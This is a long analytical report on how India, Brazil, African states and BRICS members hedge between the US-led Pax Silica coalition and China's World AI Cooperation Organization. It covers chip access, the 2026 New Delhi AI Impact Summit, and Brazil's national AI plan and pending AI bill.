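# India, Brazil, the African Union and BRICS between US-led and China-led AI governance

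## Hedging, non-alignment and the two AI blocs

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each offers other countries chips and models, finance to pay for them, and a seat in institutions that discuss how governments should manage the technology. India, Brazil and the 55 member states of the African Union receive offers from both. They belong to the Global South, a political label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. India and Brazil also helped found BRICS, a consensus-based forum named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa that has since grown to eleven members. India, Brazil and the African states still depend on foreign companies for much of their compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models.

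Most of these governments have declined to choose between Washington and Beijing. Commentators usually call this hedging and often apply the word to any country that does business with both powers, but international relations scholars use it more narrowly.

### What counts as hedging

In finance, a hedge is a second bet that pays out if the main one fails. Kuik Cheng-Chwee, a Malaysian political scientist, applied the idea to states in *The Essence of Hedging* (2008), a study of how Malaysia and Singapore dealt with a rising China. In Kuik's account, a state hedges when, under high stakes and high uncertainty, it pursues several policies whose effects work against each other. Malaysia and Singapore traded with China and drew it into regional organisations, which would pay off if China stayed friendly. They also kept up defence ties with Western powers in case it did not. Kuik's later work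 stresses that hedging governments deliberately refuse to take sides, and that they accept contradictions in their policy because these leave them something to fall back on.

In *Meeting the China Challenge* (2005), a study of Southeast Asia, Evelyn Goh describes hedging as a middle position that governments take when the simpler alternatives all look bad. It spares them from choosing one power at the obvious expense of another.

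Darren Lim and Zack Cooper thought such definitions were too broad. Nearly every country in Asia trades with China and talks to the United States, so nearly every country would count as a hedger. In *Reassessing Hedging* (2015), they limited the term to conduct that involves a trade-off. A hedging state leaves it unclear how far its security interests match those of a great power. It gains freedom of action but gives up some of the protection of a firm alliance. Trade that does not harm a government's relations with either power falls outside their definition.

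Put simply, then, hedging means keeping useful ties with rival powers at once, so that no single one can dictate terms if relations sour. It differs from balancing, in which a state arms itself or finds allies against a power it fears, and from joining the stronger side, which scholars call bandwagoning. It also differs from non-alignment, the Cold War policy of joining neither superpower's alliance. A non-aligned government stayed out of both camps, whereas a hedging government goes part of the way into each. Indecision is harder to tell apart from the outside, since an undecided government and a hedging one may give the same vague speeches. The difference lies in what they have committed. Three questions bring it out:

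1. Does the government hold commitments on both sides?
2. Do those commitments cost it anything, in money, in market access or in the goodwill of the other power?
3. Could it leave either side without crippling damage?

A government that can answer yes to all three is hedging. If it gives up nothing to maintain ties with both powers, it is only dividing its business between them. If it could end its ties with Beijing but not with Washington, or the reverse, it has in practice aligned itself, however its diplomats describe the policy. A country's answers may also differ for chips, models and diplomacy.

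### The American offer

Pax Silica is a coalition on AI, chip and mineral supply chains that the US State Department launched in December 2025. It aims to reduce dependence on vulnerable suppliers and expand production in countries its members trust, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. The first seven signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25. Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026) reported that India signed on 20 February 2026, partly in the hope of better access to semiconductors and critical minerals.

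The Pax Silica Declaration is a political framework for coordinating supply chains and economic security, not a treaty, and it obliges signatories to do rather little. A separate AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 countries had signed by August, goes further into domestic policy. Its signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The stronger inducements are the benefits members may receive. In June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) described one of these, Pax Pass, a planned scheme of pre-approved, faster processing for partners that ship AI goods through Panama. The Carnegie Endowment's assessment of what India might gain (2026) recorded that some observers expect a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.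 It also noted that the State Department had always presented the initiative as being about AI more than semiconductors.

The commercial half of the offer is the American AI Exports Program, which helps foreign buyers build national AI systems on American chips, cloud services and models while sensitive data stays inside their borders. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) listed its parts as officials presented them in New Delhi in February 2026:

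- a National Champions Initiative, under the Commerce Department, that would fit a partner country's leading AI firms into export packages
- a Tech Corps within the Peace Corps to help with deployment
- new finance channels through the International Development Finance Corporation, the Export-Import Bank, the Trade and Development Agency and the Millennium Challenge Corporation

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, pitched all this in terms of AI sovereignty, meaning a state's control over the data, compute, models and rules its AI depends on.

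That pitch has an obvious weakness. The US government can restrict what American firms export, so a buyer that keeps its data at home could still lose access to the model that processes it. The National reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced the American company Anthropic to disable access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Asked about the restriction, a State Department representative said there was no conflict between American technology dominance and the protection of critical technologies, and that Pax Silica rested on that understanding.

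In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. The rule placed few limits on 18 close allies, blocked almost all sales to China, Russia and other states under US arms embargoes, and capped sales to everyone else, including India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Trump administration revoked the rule that May, before most of it took effect, but the US government still decides through export licences who may buy the best chips.

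### The Chinese offer

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will be based. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes AI cooperation and global AI governance. A council of members makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China.

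WAICO's main promise is help with building AI capacity. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua on the organisation's three areas of work, puts training, joint research and technical cooperation first. WAICO would also match countries that need AI systems with those that can supply them, encourage shared open-source projects, and support the UN's work on AI. China can also offer its cheap, open-source models, which its officials presented at a UN meeting in early July as a public good that could narrow global inequality in AI, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which drew on Reuters.

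Sun and Zhou wrote that joining does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties and places no "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. This assurance comes from Chinese state media, and "unnecessary" is open to interpretation. But none of the accounts from Sun and Zhou, the ministry or SESEC mentions a duty to buy Chinese technology, adopt Chinese standards or avoid American suppliers. SESEC worries that members might still adopt Chinese standards by default, despite the open structure, because most have limited technical capabilities.

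Signing is also only a first step. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that in November 2026 China became the first founding member to approve the agreement, and that the organisation was still preparing for full operation.

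Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This brought the total to 37, and SESEC published the full list. In November, EconoTimes gave the total as 38 but did not name the additional signatory. Thirteen of the 37 are African, a little under a quarter of the African Union's membership. Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia signed at the ceremony, and Sudan, Tanzania and Togo followed.

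BRICS members are split over the two AI blocs. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026) counts eleven BRICS members, and the table compares them with SESEC's list for WAICO and the Pax Silica members that The National named in June.

| BRICS member | WAICO agreement | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| China | Signed 16 July 2026, approved in November | Not named |
| Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa | Signed 16 July 2026 | Not named |
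| Iran | Signed 31 July 2026 | Not named |
| India | Not on the list | Signed 20 February 2026 |
| UAE | Not on the list | Signed by late January 2026 |
| Egypt, Saudi Arabia | Not on the list | Not named |

Seven of the eleven chose the Chinese organisation, two chose the American coalition, and none appears in both columns.

### The United Nations route

A government that wants a say in AI governance without joining a great power's project can work through the UN. The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325 (2025) set the terms for two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and other interested groups discuss that evidence and compare approaches. It first took place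 in July 2026.

The UN appeals to developing countries largely because they are already members. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, took part in none. Each of those countries has a seat at the General Assembly and a vote equal to that of the United States or China. They can also take part without signalling whose chips they mean to buy. But neither UN body can supply compute or bind a company, so a government that relies on the UN for its voice must still look elsewhere for its technology.

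Kratsios said in New Delhi that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI, and at the July dialogue American representatives argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. Brookings nonetheless saw some American openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation, since the United States endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration.

China's official statements back the UN and describe WAICO as supporting it. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative that President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. He also said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI, and that every nation needs a seat at the table. A sceptic would note that China has still created a separate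 organization in Shanghai. But governments that favour the UN route can accept the Chinese position much more easily than the American one, which probably made signing in Shanghai look less like taking sides.

### The UAE and the price of American chips

The UAE joined BRICS in January 2024, while its leading AI company, G42, was cutting ties with China. The Abu Dhabi firm, chaired by the country's national security adviser, had bought Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese technology companies. It also wanted American chips, but American officials and members of Congress feared that technology sold to G42 would leak to China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. G42's investment arm then sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion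 investment in G42, under an agreement that gave the US and UAE governments security assurances.

The UAE has since moved further in the same direction. The UAE and Qatar became the eighth and ninth signatories of Pax Silica, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). The National reported that in March 2026, during the Iran war, Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the coalition, said events had made the US-UAE AI partnership "even more meaningful". In July 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East ran a headline alongside its article *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) that the United States had relaxed its chip curbs on the UAE after the UAE's support in the war.

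The UAE keeps its diplomatic options open by belonging to BRICS alongside China and Russia, but it has aligned with the United States on compute. BRICS membership gives it no AI hardware and requires no sacrifice that would trouble Washington. Its decisions on equipment and investments, which did require sacrifices, all favoured the United States. If the UAE left BRICS, its data centres would run as before, while a break with Washington would cut off the supply of new chips.

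### Whether "bloc" is the right word

A bloc is a group of states that accept common rules or supply chains under one leading power. Pax Silica and WAICO have nearly separate memberships, which is roughly what one would expect of blocs. Kazakhstan is the only state on both The National's list of Pax Silica members and SESEC's list for WAICO. It is the standard example in the usual argument against calling the two groups blocs, which is that their memberships overlap. Kazakhstan was a founding signatory of WAICO, where its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership.

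The better argument against calling the two groups blocs is that their members have accepted few obligations. WAICO has not begun full operation and, according to available accounts, leaves its members free to deal with anyone. Pax Silica has a clearer purpose and a leader that controls scarce goods, but it is based on declarations, and it admitted Kazakhstan. Neither resembles the Cold War alliances, whose members had to defend each other and could not also join the other side. Pax Silica can reasonably be called a coalition, while WAICO is so far a forum with a treaty.

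Hardware is the exception. G42 had to remove Chinese equipment before it could obtain American chips. The United States could impose that choice because it controlled chips that G42 could not get elsewhere, not because of any declaration or treaty. If American officials began to ask the same of whole countries, perhaps starting with Kazakhstan, the word "bloc" would become accurate.

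## India: strategic autonomy and the 2026 AI Impact Summit

India joined Pax Silica, an American coalition, on the last day of an AI summit it hosted in New Delhi. The United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration. Indian officials saw no conflict between hosting the summit and joining the coalition. They describe their foreign policy as strategic autonomy, which means choosing partners issue by issue.

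### From non-alignment to strategic autonomy

Jawaharlal Nehru, soon to be India's first prime minister, announced the older policy of non-alignment in a radio broadcast in September 1946, saying India would keep away from "the power politics of groups". In 1961 he founded the Non-Aligned Movement with the leaders of Yugoslavia, Egypt, Ghana and Indonesia. He thought a non-aligned country could still accept help. His government took American grain and Soviet steel plants, and he asked Washington for military support when China attacked in 1962. India stayed in the movement even after his daughter, Indira Gandhi, signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971 that committed the two governments to consult if either was attacked.

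After the Soviet Union collapsed, India no longer had two rival blocs to stay out of, and its governments began to speak of strategic autonomy instead of non-alignment. S. Jaishankar, foreign minister since 2019, gave the fullest official account in his book *The India Way* (2020). He wrote that India should "engage America, manage China, cultivate Europe, reassure Russia" and bring Japan into play. In a 2019 lecture that he reworked for the book, he called hedging a delicate exercise that India could not avoid in a multipolar world. Jaishankar judges commitments by what India gains from them rather than by whose camp they belong to, as Nehru did.

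In December 2026 the foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told a parliamentary panel that strategic autonomy and multi-alignment still guided India, according to The New Indian Express's *India sticks to strategic autonomy amid US tariff tensions, West Asia conflict* (2026). He also said that a trade agreement with the United States was imminent.

In a speech that month, Jaishankar applied the idea to AI, arguing that it would reshape the global order and that India therefore needed both national capabilities and trusted partners (Hindustan Times, *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships*, 2026). His emphasis had been different in September, when he told a meeting of developing countries at the UN that AI must not create new divides (Hindustan Times, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*, 2026). India wants to represent countries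 that lack AI while buying the technology from the country that has most of it.

### A summit about access

The summit series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 as a closed meeting about the dangers of advanced AI. Governments there, including those of the United States, China and India, warned that such AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable in their models. The theme of the 2025 Paris summit was "action", and that of the 2026 New Delhi summit was "impact".

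About 300,000 people came to New Delhi for the summit, which Brookings described as more of a trade show than a policy conference. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said the government had deliberately made the event open to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. Brookings attributed the wider shift from safety to adoption to a fear in much of the world that cost, regulation or unsuitable systems would shut people out of AI. The programme still covered safety, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, presented an international scientific report on AI risks.

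The companies' promises changed too. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, leading foreign developers and Indian firms volunteered to produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. A second commitment concerned AI in under-represented languages. Both commitments could help India, where many people speak languages that AI systems handle badly, but they don't limit what a company may build. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, noted that they also made no overt mention of earlier efforts to coordinate governments' response to AI risks.

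Prime Minister Narendra Modi posed for photographs with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The American delegation included Kratsios from the White House and senior State and Commerce department officials, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). NewsX reported that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, counted more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges.

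China was "all but absent" from the summit, in Perrigo's words. It fell in the week of Chinese New Year, which offered a diplomatic explanation, but India and China are also strategic adversaries. The most conspicuous Chinese presence may have been a robot dog that an Indian university presented as a domestic innovation. The university lost its place in the exhibition when the robot's Chinese origin came out.

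### What the declaration contains

The AI Impact declaration has seven pillars, called chakras. The signatories mention at least one voluntary initiative under each. The table follows the text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

| Pillar | Initiative | What signatories do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources | Take note |
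| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying and enlarging successful projects | Take note |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice | Recognize its development |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Take note |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices | Take note |
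| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development | Take note |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Voluntary principles and a playbook on resilient infrastructure | Recognize the principles, take note of the playbook |

The choice of verbs in the New Delhi text matters because diplomats use "take note of" to acknowledge something without approving it. The UN General Assembly has formally said that the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The signatories accept no deadlines, spending targets or reporting duties, and they create no body to check on progress. Their firmest promise is to remain committed to "advancing our shared aspirations".

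The declaration's signatories agree to foster a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty", and the charter on access is to respect national laws. These phrases protect governments from outside interference but do not help those without chips or models to obtain them, which is what many developing countries mean by AI sovereignty. The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "governance".

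The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that European diplomats received on 10 February. It is almost identical to the final declaration, so negotiators had settled on voluntary wording before the leaders arrived.

### Why so many governments endorsed it

Counts of the New Delhi Declaration's endorsers differ because India let governments endorse it after the summit closed, as the IT ministry indicated in Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). On 21 February the government broadcaster reported 88 endorsers in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Vaishnaw broke this down into 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*. The embassy's later list has 89: 87 countries, the European Union and the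 International Fund for Agricultural Development. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91.

The United States had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, though India and China both signed it. Its signatories had called for more coordination in the international governance of AI, which the Trump administration rejects. The Indian text contains no such call, and it endorses "industry-led voluntary measures", which fits American policy well. Commerce probably mattered too, since Kratsios had come to promote American AI exports and a refusal would have embarrassed the host.

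Critics found the summit's output too general to matter. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo that "lots of correct words" had served a narrative of inevitability, and that she was still waiting for discussions about lost jobs and power supply. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued that other governments have no means of forcing a global agreement, because companies build frontier systems almost entirely in the United States, with a few in China.

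The embassy's list of signatories includes the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran. India's defenders can argue that this breadth was the achievement, and a stricter text would have lost some of these countries. But the United States and China had already signed the Bletchley declaration together in 2023, which at least mentioned the dangers. After the United States refused to sign in Paris, India got the rivals to sign the same text again by removing what they disagreed about, and China gave up nothing by signing.

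### What India signed with the United States

India was not among the first signatories of Pax Silica in December 2025, after a year of strained relations with Washington. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, attributed the strain to tariff disputes and Indian anger at President Trump's involvement in the India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025. In January the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said India would be invited to join. At the signing he called Pax Silica the coalition that would "define the 21st century economic and technological order", according to Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026).

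The two governments also signed a joint statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership as a bilateral addendum to the Pax Silica Declaration. They rejected what they called the "paralysis of fear" about AI and pledged to align their regulatory systems, according to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, said both sides would adopt rules that promote innovation and investment and would let companies "test, deploy, and scale rapidly", Lokmat Times reported.

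The pledge covers domestic law, which supply-chain agreements rarely do. It probably required little change in Indian policy, because the government had already published guidelines in November 2025 that relied on existing laws instead of a new AI act. A future government that wanted stricter rules would find the pledge harder to keep.

India's bilateral text from February also turned out to be close to a standard form rather than a special arrangement, since a later statement for many countries resembles it. The Indian version bases the future of AI on "trusted collaboration, economic security, and free enterprise", as quoted by Kerala Kaumudi. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* keeps the first two and replaces free enterprise with "innovation, and fair competition".

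### Whether India has given up non-alignment

The argument that it has runs as follows:

1. A non-aligned state stays out of arrangements that one great power leads against another.
2. Pax Silica is such an arrangement.
3. India joined it, promised to align its AI regulation with that of the United States, and stayed out of the Chinese organisation, WAICO.
4. India is therefore no longer non-aligned in AI.

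The opening premise describes Nehru's ideal better than India's conduct, as India's 1971 treaty with the Soviet Union shows. But Indira Gandhi's critics said at the time that she had compromised non-alignment, so the precedent is inconclusive.

Pax Silica is at least partly about China, though Helberg denies that it is directed against anyone and has said that it "is really not about China, it is about America", according to India's World's *India Joins Pax Silica*. The coalition aims to secure supplies of rare earths and magnets. The same article notes that China refines nearly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, and that India's car and electronics makers suffered when Chinese magnet shipments stopped. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, goes further, describing the coalition as the front end of an effort to spread American technology and contain China's.

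Singapore and the UAE joined before India, and neither has a mutual defence treaty with Washington. But India's World also called India the first member without an American defence treaty, which makes India's entry look like a sharper break than it was. India took on no military duties by signing.

The argument mostly succeeds if non-alignment means what Nehru said in 1946, but Indian officials would reply that India no longer follows that policy. Strategic autonomy allows an agreement with Washington on chips, membership of BRICS with China and Russia, and separate arrangements with other countries, such as the one in PMIndia's *India-Japan Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The Japanese example is weaker evidence of autonomy than it looks, because Japan is an American ally and a founding signatory of Pax Silica.

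A government could use this reply to excuse any collection of agreements, including one that left it wholly dependent. Autonomy has to mean that India could refuse American terms, or leave, and withstand the consequences, though it need not make everything at home. Brookings and its research partners consider full self-sufficiency in AI infeasible for most countries, and recommend that governments identify their dependencies and spread them among several suppliers. They cite India as a good example, though its record is much better on models than on chips.

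### Chips and data centres

The government's main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, subsidises access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Private companies buy and run the chips, and the government pays part of the cost for approved users. The pool had 38,000 GPUs at the time of the summit, and Vaishnaw announced 20,000 more. By October, the latest round of bidding covered 10,000, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

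The chips came from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google. Buying from five companies protects India against a shortage at one of them, but all five are American, so a single decision in Washington could stop new sales from all of them. The Biden chip rule, since revoked, would have capped India's imports. Bhandari noted that Pax Silica had no licensing requirements attached "yet", and urged Washington to assure buyers that it would not arbitrarily withdraw its technology. He added that China is no easy alternative, because American export controls have left Chinese firms short of chips and they serve their home market first.

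The pool's second problem is a lack of customers. A senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and the government planned to encourage the companies to rent capacity worldwide. It also planned to guarantee the winners of the latest round an income by buying five years of computing time from them. By August it had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). A pool of 38,000 GPUs could supply that in about ten days. This is a small amount, even if the builders of large models receive their time separately.

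India has also been slow to spend public money on AI. It allocated 20 billion rupees for the year to March 2026 and spent 3.79 billion, according to *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* in India's World.

On compute, India has in practice aligned with the United States. Google plans a $15 billion AI hub in the port city of Visakhapatnam, more than ten times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. In December 2025 Microsoft promised $17.5 billion over four years, and Amazon promised $35 billion by 2030 across all its Indian businesses. Raja Mohan regards such investments as evidence of mutual need, since American companies want India's engineers and its market. That gives India some bargaining power. A company with a $15 billion site would lobby hard against an American order cutting off exports to India, but it could not overrule one.

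### Indian models and Chinese ones

India has more room to choose its models. The IndiaAI Mission supports 20 models from 12 developers, and several are already public. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that officials said in November 2026 that the government might tell critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely, with defence and aerospace among the priorities. One official said some Indian models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of the leading models, but he named no test, so the figure is hard to interpret. The plan would at least prevent any foreign government from disabling a model the Indian armed forces relied on, though they would still run it on foreign chips.

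The startup Sarvam, India's best-known AI developer, shows how far commercial practice differs from this ambition. On 17 November, Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported this warning from Sarvam's co-founder, Vivek Raghavan. The same week, Sarvam began selling access to models from the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI alongside its own, which caused an online backlash, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026). The government denied that Sarvam had misused public support, and the company said its commercial service ran on GPUs bought with private money, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

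Critics overlooked that Beijing could not switch off the Chinese models Sarvam already hosts in India, because their developers have released the weights, the numerical values that make a model work. Beijing could still stop the release of future versions. By contrast, the June restriction on Anthropic's models cut off foreign users at once, although the Commerce Department soon lifted it after the company added safeguards. Industry executives also say that the Chinese models can cut the cost of deployment to about a tenth, India's World reported. The models carry other risks, including hidden flaws and political censorship, but they are a reasonable second source for an Indian company worried about losing access.

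### Staying out of WAICO

India's position on the Chinese organisation has barely changed. In August 2025, before Modi travelled to a regional summit in China, unnamed officials described a "calibrated" response in which India could endorse language welcoming cooperation on AI without joining the new body, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body*. In July 2026 India sent a mid-level delegation to the AI conference in Shanghai, but it was the only one of the five countries BRICS is named after that did not sign the WAICO agreement.

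*The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in The Week, warned that this could isolate India while other developing countries write rules without it. That is a real risk if WAICO's standards spread, but WAICO is not yet fully operational, and India could apply to join later.

Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, so Pax Silica membership does not explain the decision. India's dispute with China predates both groups. Soldiers from the two countries fought on their Himalayan border in 2020, and India then banned many Chinese apps and kept the equipment maker Huawei out of its 5G networks. Bhandari expects any Indian ban on Chinese AI suppliers to be India's own decision, as with Huawei, rather than a favour to Washington.

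India is autonomous in the sense that it makes its own decisions, but it is not hedging between the United States and China, because its specific agreements on AI are with the United States and its partners. The closest it comes to balancing these with ties to China is that Indian companies use Chinese models, which they adopted to save money.

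## Brazil and the African Union: national and regional strategies

In July 2026 Brazil signed the WAICO agreement, which India avoided, although American firms supply Brazil's AI chips and much of its cloud computing. The African Union (AU) did not sign it, because each member decides for itself whether to join. Thirteen members had joined by the end of July.

### Brazil in Shanghai and at the UN

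Esther Dweck, Brazil's minister for public-sector management and innovation, attended the WAICO signing ceremony, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Farinelli (2026), in *Brasil adere iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, quoted the foreign ministry's explanation, which stressed safe, ethical and human-centred uses of AI and did not mention rivalry. Brazilian journalists were more direct. IstoÉ's *Governança IA Brasil* (2026) presented WAICO as a counterweight to Pax Silica, and Silva (2026), in *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, called Brazil's membership a hedge. Brazil has committed itself to little so far. It had not ratified the agreement by early November, and its Congress must approve such a treaty before the president can ratify it.

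President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva would prefer the UN to govern AI. He told the General Assembly in September 2024 that an oligopoly of knowledge was forming, and he called for intergovernmental governance in which every state has a seat. He made the same case in 2025, when Brazil chaired BRICS. He argues that AI will affect every country, including those without leading AI companies, so all of them should help write the rules.

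WAICO fits this argument imperfectly, because it has fewer than 40 signatories, compared with the UN's 193 members, and is based in China, one of the two countries that already dominate the technology. Brazil can reply that China has promised to support the UN's work, and that founding members have more influence over an organisation's rules than countries that join later.

Brazil's government has also said that the country should not depend on a single technological model, Chinese or Western, according to *Adhesión de Brasil a entidad sobre IA impulsada por China* (2026), by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a Brazilian sociologist Xinhua interviewed, wanted a closer alliance with China but said Brazil needed its own strategy. He complained that universities and the government lacked domestic computing capacity and instead spent their money sustaining large foreign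 technology companies.

### The national plan and foreign data centres

In July 2024, Brazil's government answered that complaint with a national AI plan for 2024 to 2028, budgeted at 23 billion reais, then about $4 billion.

| Part of the plan | Billion reais |
|---|---|
| Innovation in companies | 13.79 |
| Infrastructure and AI development | 5.79 |
| Public services | 1.76 |
| Training and skills | 1.15 |
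| Projects for immediate effect | 0.44 |
| Regulation and governance | 0.10 |

More than half of the total is credit, so the plan involves much less public spending than the headline figure. Its best-known project is a supercomputer that would cost 1.8 billion reais and rank among the five most powerful in the world. That budget looks optimistic, since the top-ranked American machines cost about $600 million each, nearly twice as much. Brazil would also have to buy the processors abroad, most probably from Nvidia or AMD.

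Foreign companies have together promised far more than the budget of the national plan. In September 2024 Microsoft pledged 14.7 billion reais over three years and Amazon 10.1 billion by 2034. TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, announced in December 2025 that it would invest more than 200 billion reais, almost nine times the plan's budget, in a data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará.

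The TikTok project's site is in an export zone and will mainly serve TikTok itself, so it will do little for the researchers Silveira had in mind. The project is therefore weak evidence that China is Brazil's main partner in compute. ByteDance also uses Nvidia chips in its data centres outside China, so Chinese ownership does not exempt the site from American export controls.

Lula's government has courted investors from both the United States and China. In September 2025 it suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment through a provisional measure, a decree that lapses unless Congress confirms it. In return, companies had to reserve at least a tenth of their capacity for the Brazilian market. The finance ministry estimated at the time that about 60 per cent of Brazil's digital workloads ran abroad.

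### The AI bill and American pressure

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, resembles the European Union's AI Act in that a system's legal duties depend on the risk it poses. The Senate passed its version in December 2024, with three levels:

- It bans systems of excessive risk, such as those that manipulate people into harming themselves or let a government score citizens' behaviour.
- It permits high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, medical diagnosis and criminal justice, if companies assess their effects and keep humans in charge. People could demand an explanation of a decision and contest it.
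- It places lighter duties on most other systems.

Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to 50 million reais per violation or 2 per cent of their group's revenue in Brazil. Developers would also have to pay copyright owners for works used in training.

The bill has been stuck in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until he had a deal with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Congress then put the matter off until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi had dismissed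 the idea of regulating AI at a meeting a few days earlier.

If the law passes, it will be hard to reconcile with the American AI Opportunity Statement, whose signatories promise to prefer growth to strict regulation. But Brazil's disputes with Washington over digital rules have so far concerned social media and competition more than AI. In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court made platforms liable for some illegal content they fail to remove. The next month Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing court orders against American platforms and the prosecution of his ally, former president Jair Bolsonaro. His administration also opened a trade investigation that covered Brazil's digital rules and its public payment system, Pix. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariffs did not authorise them, but the investigation rested on a different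 law.

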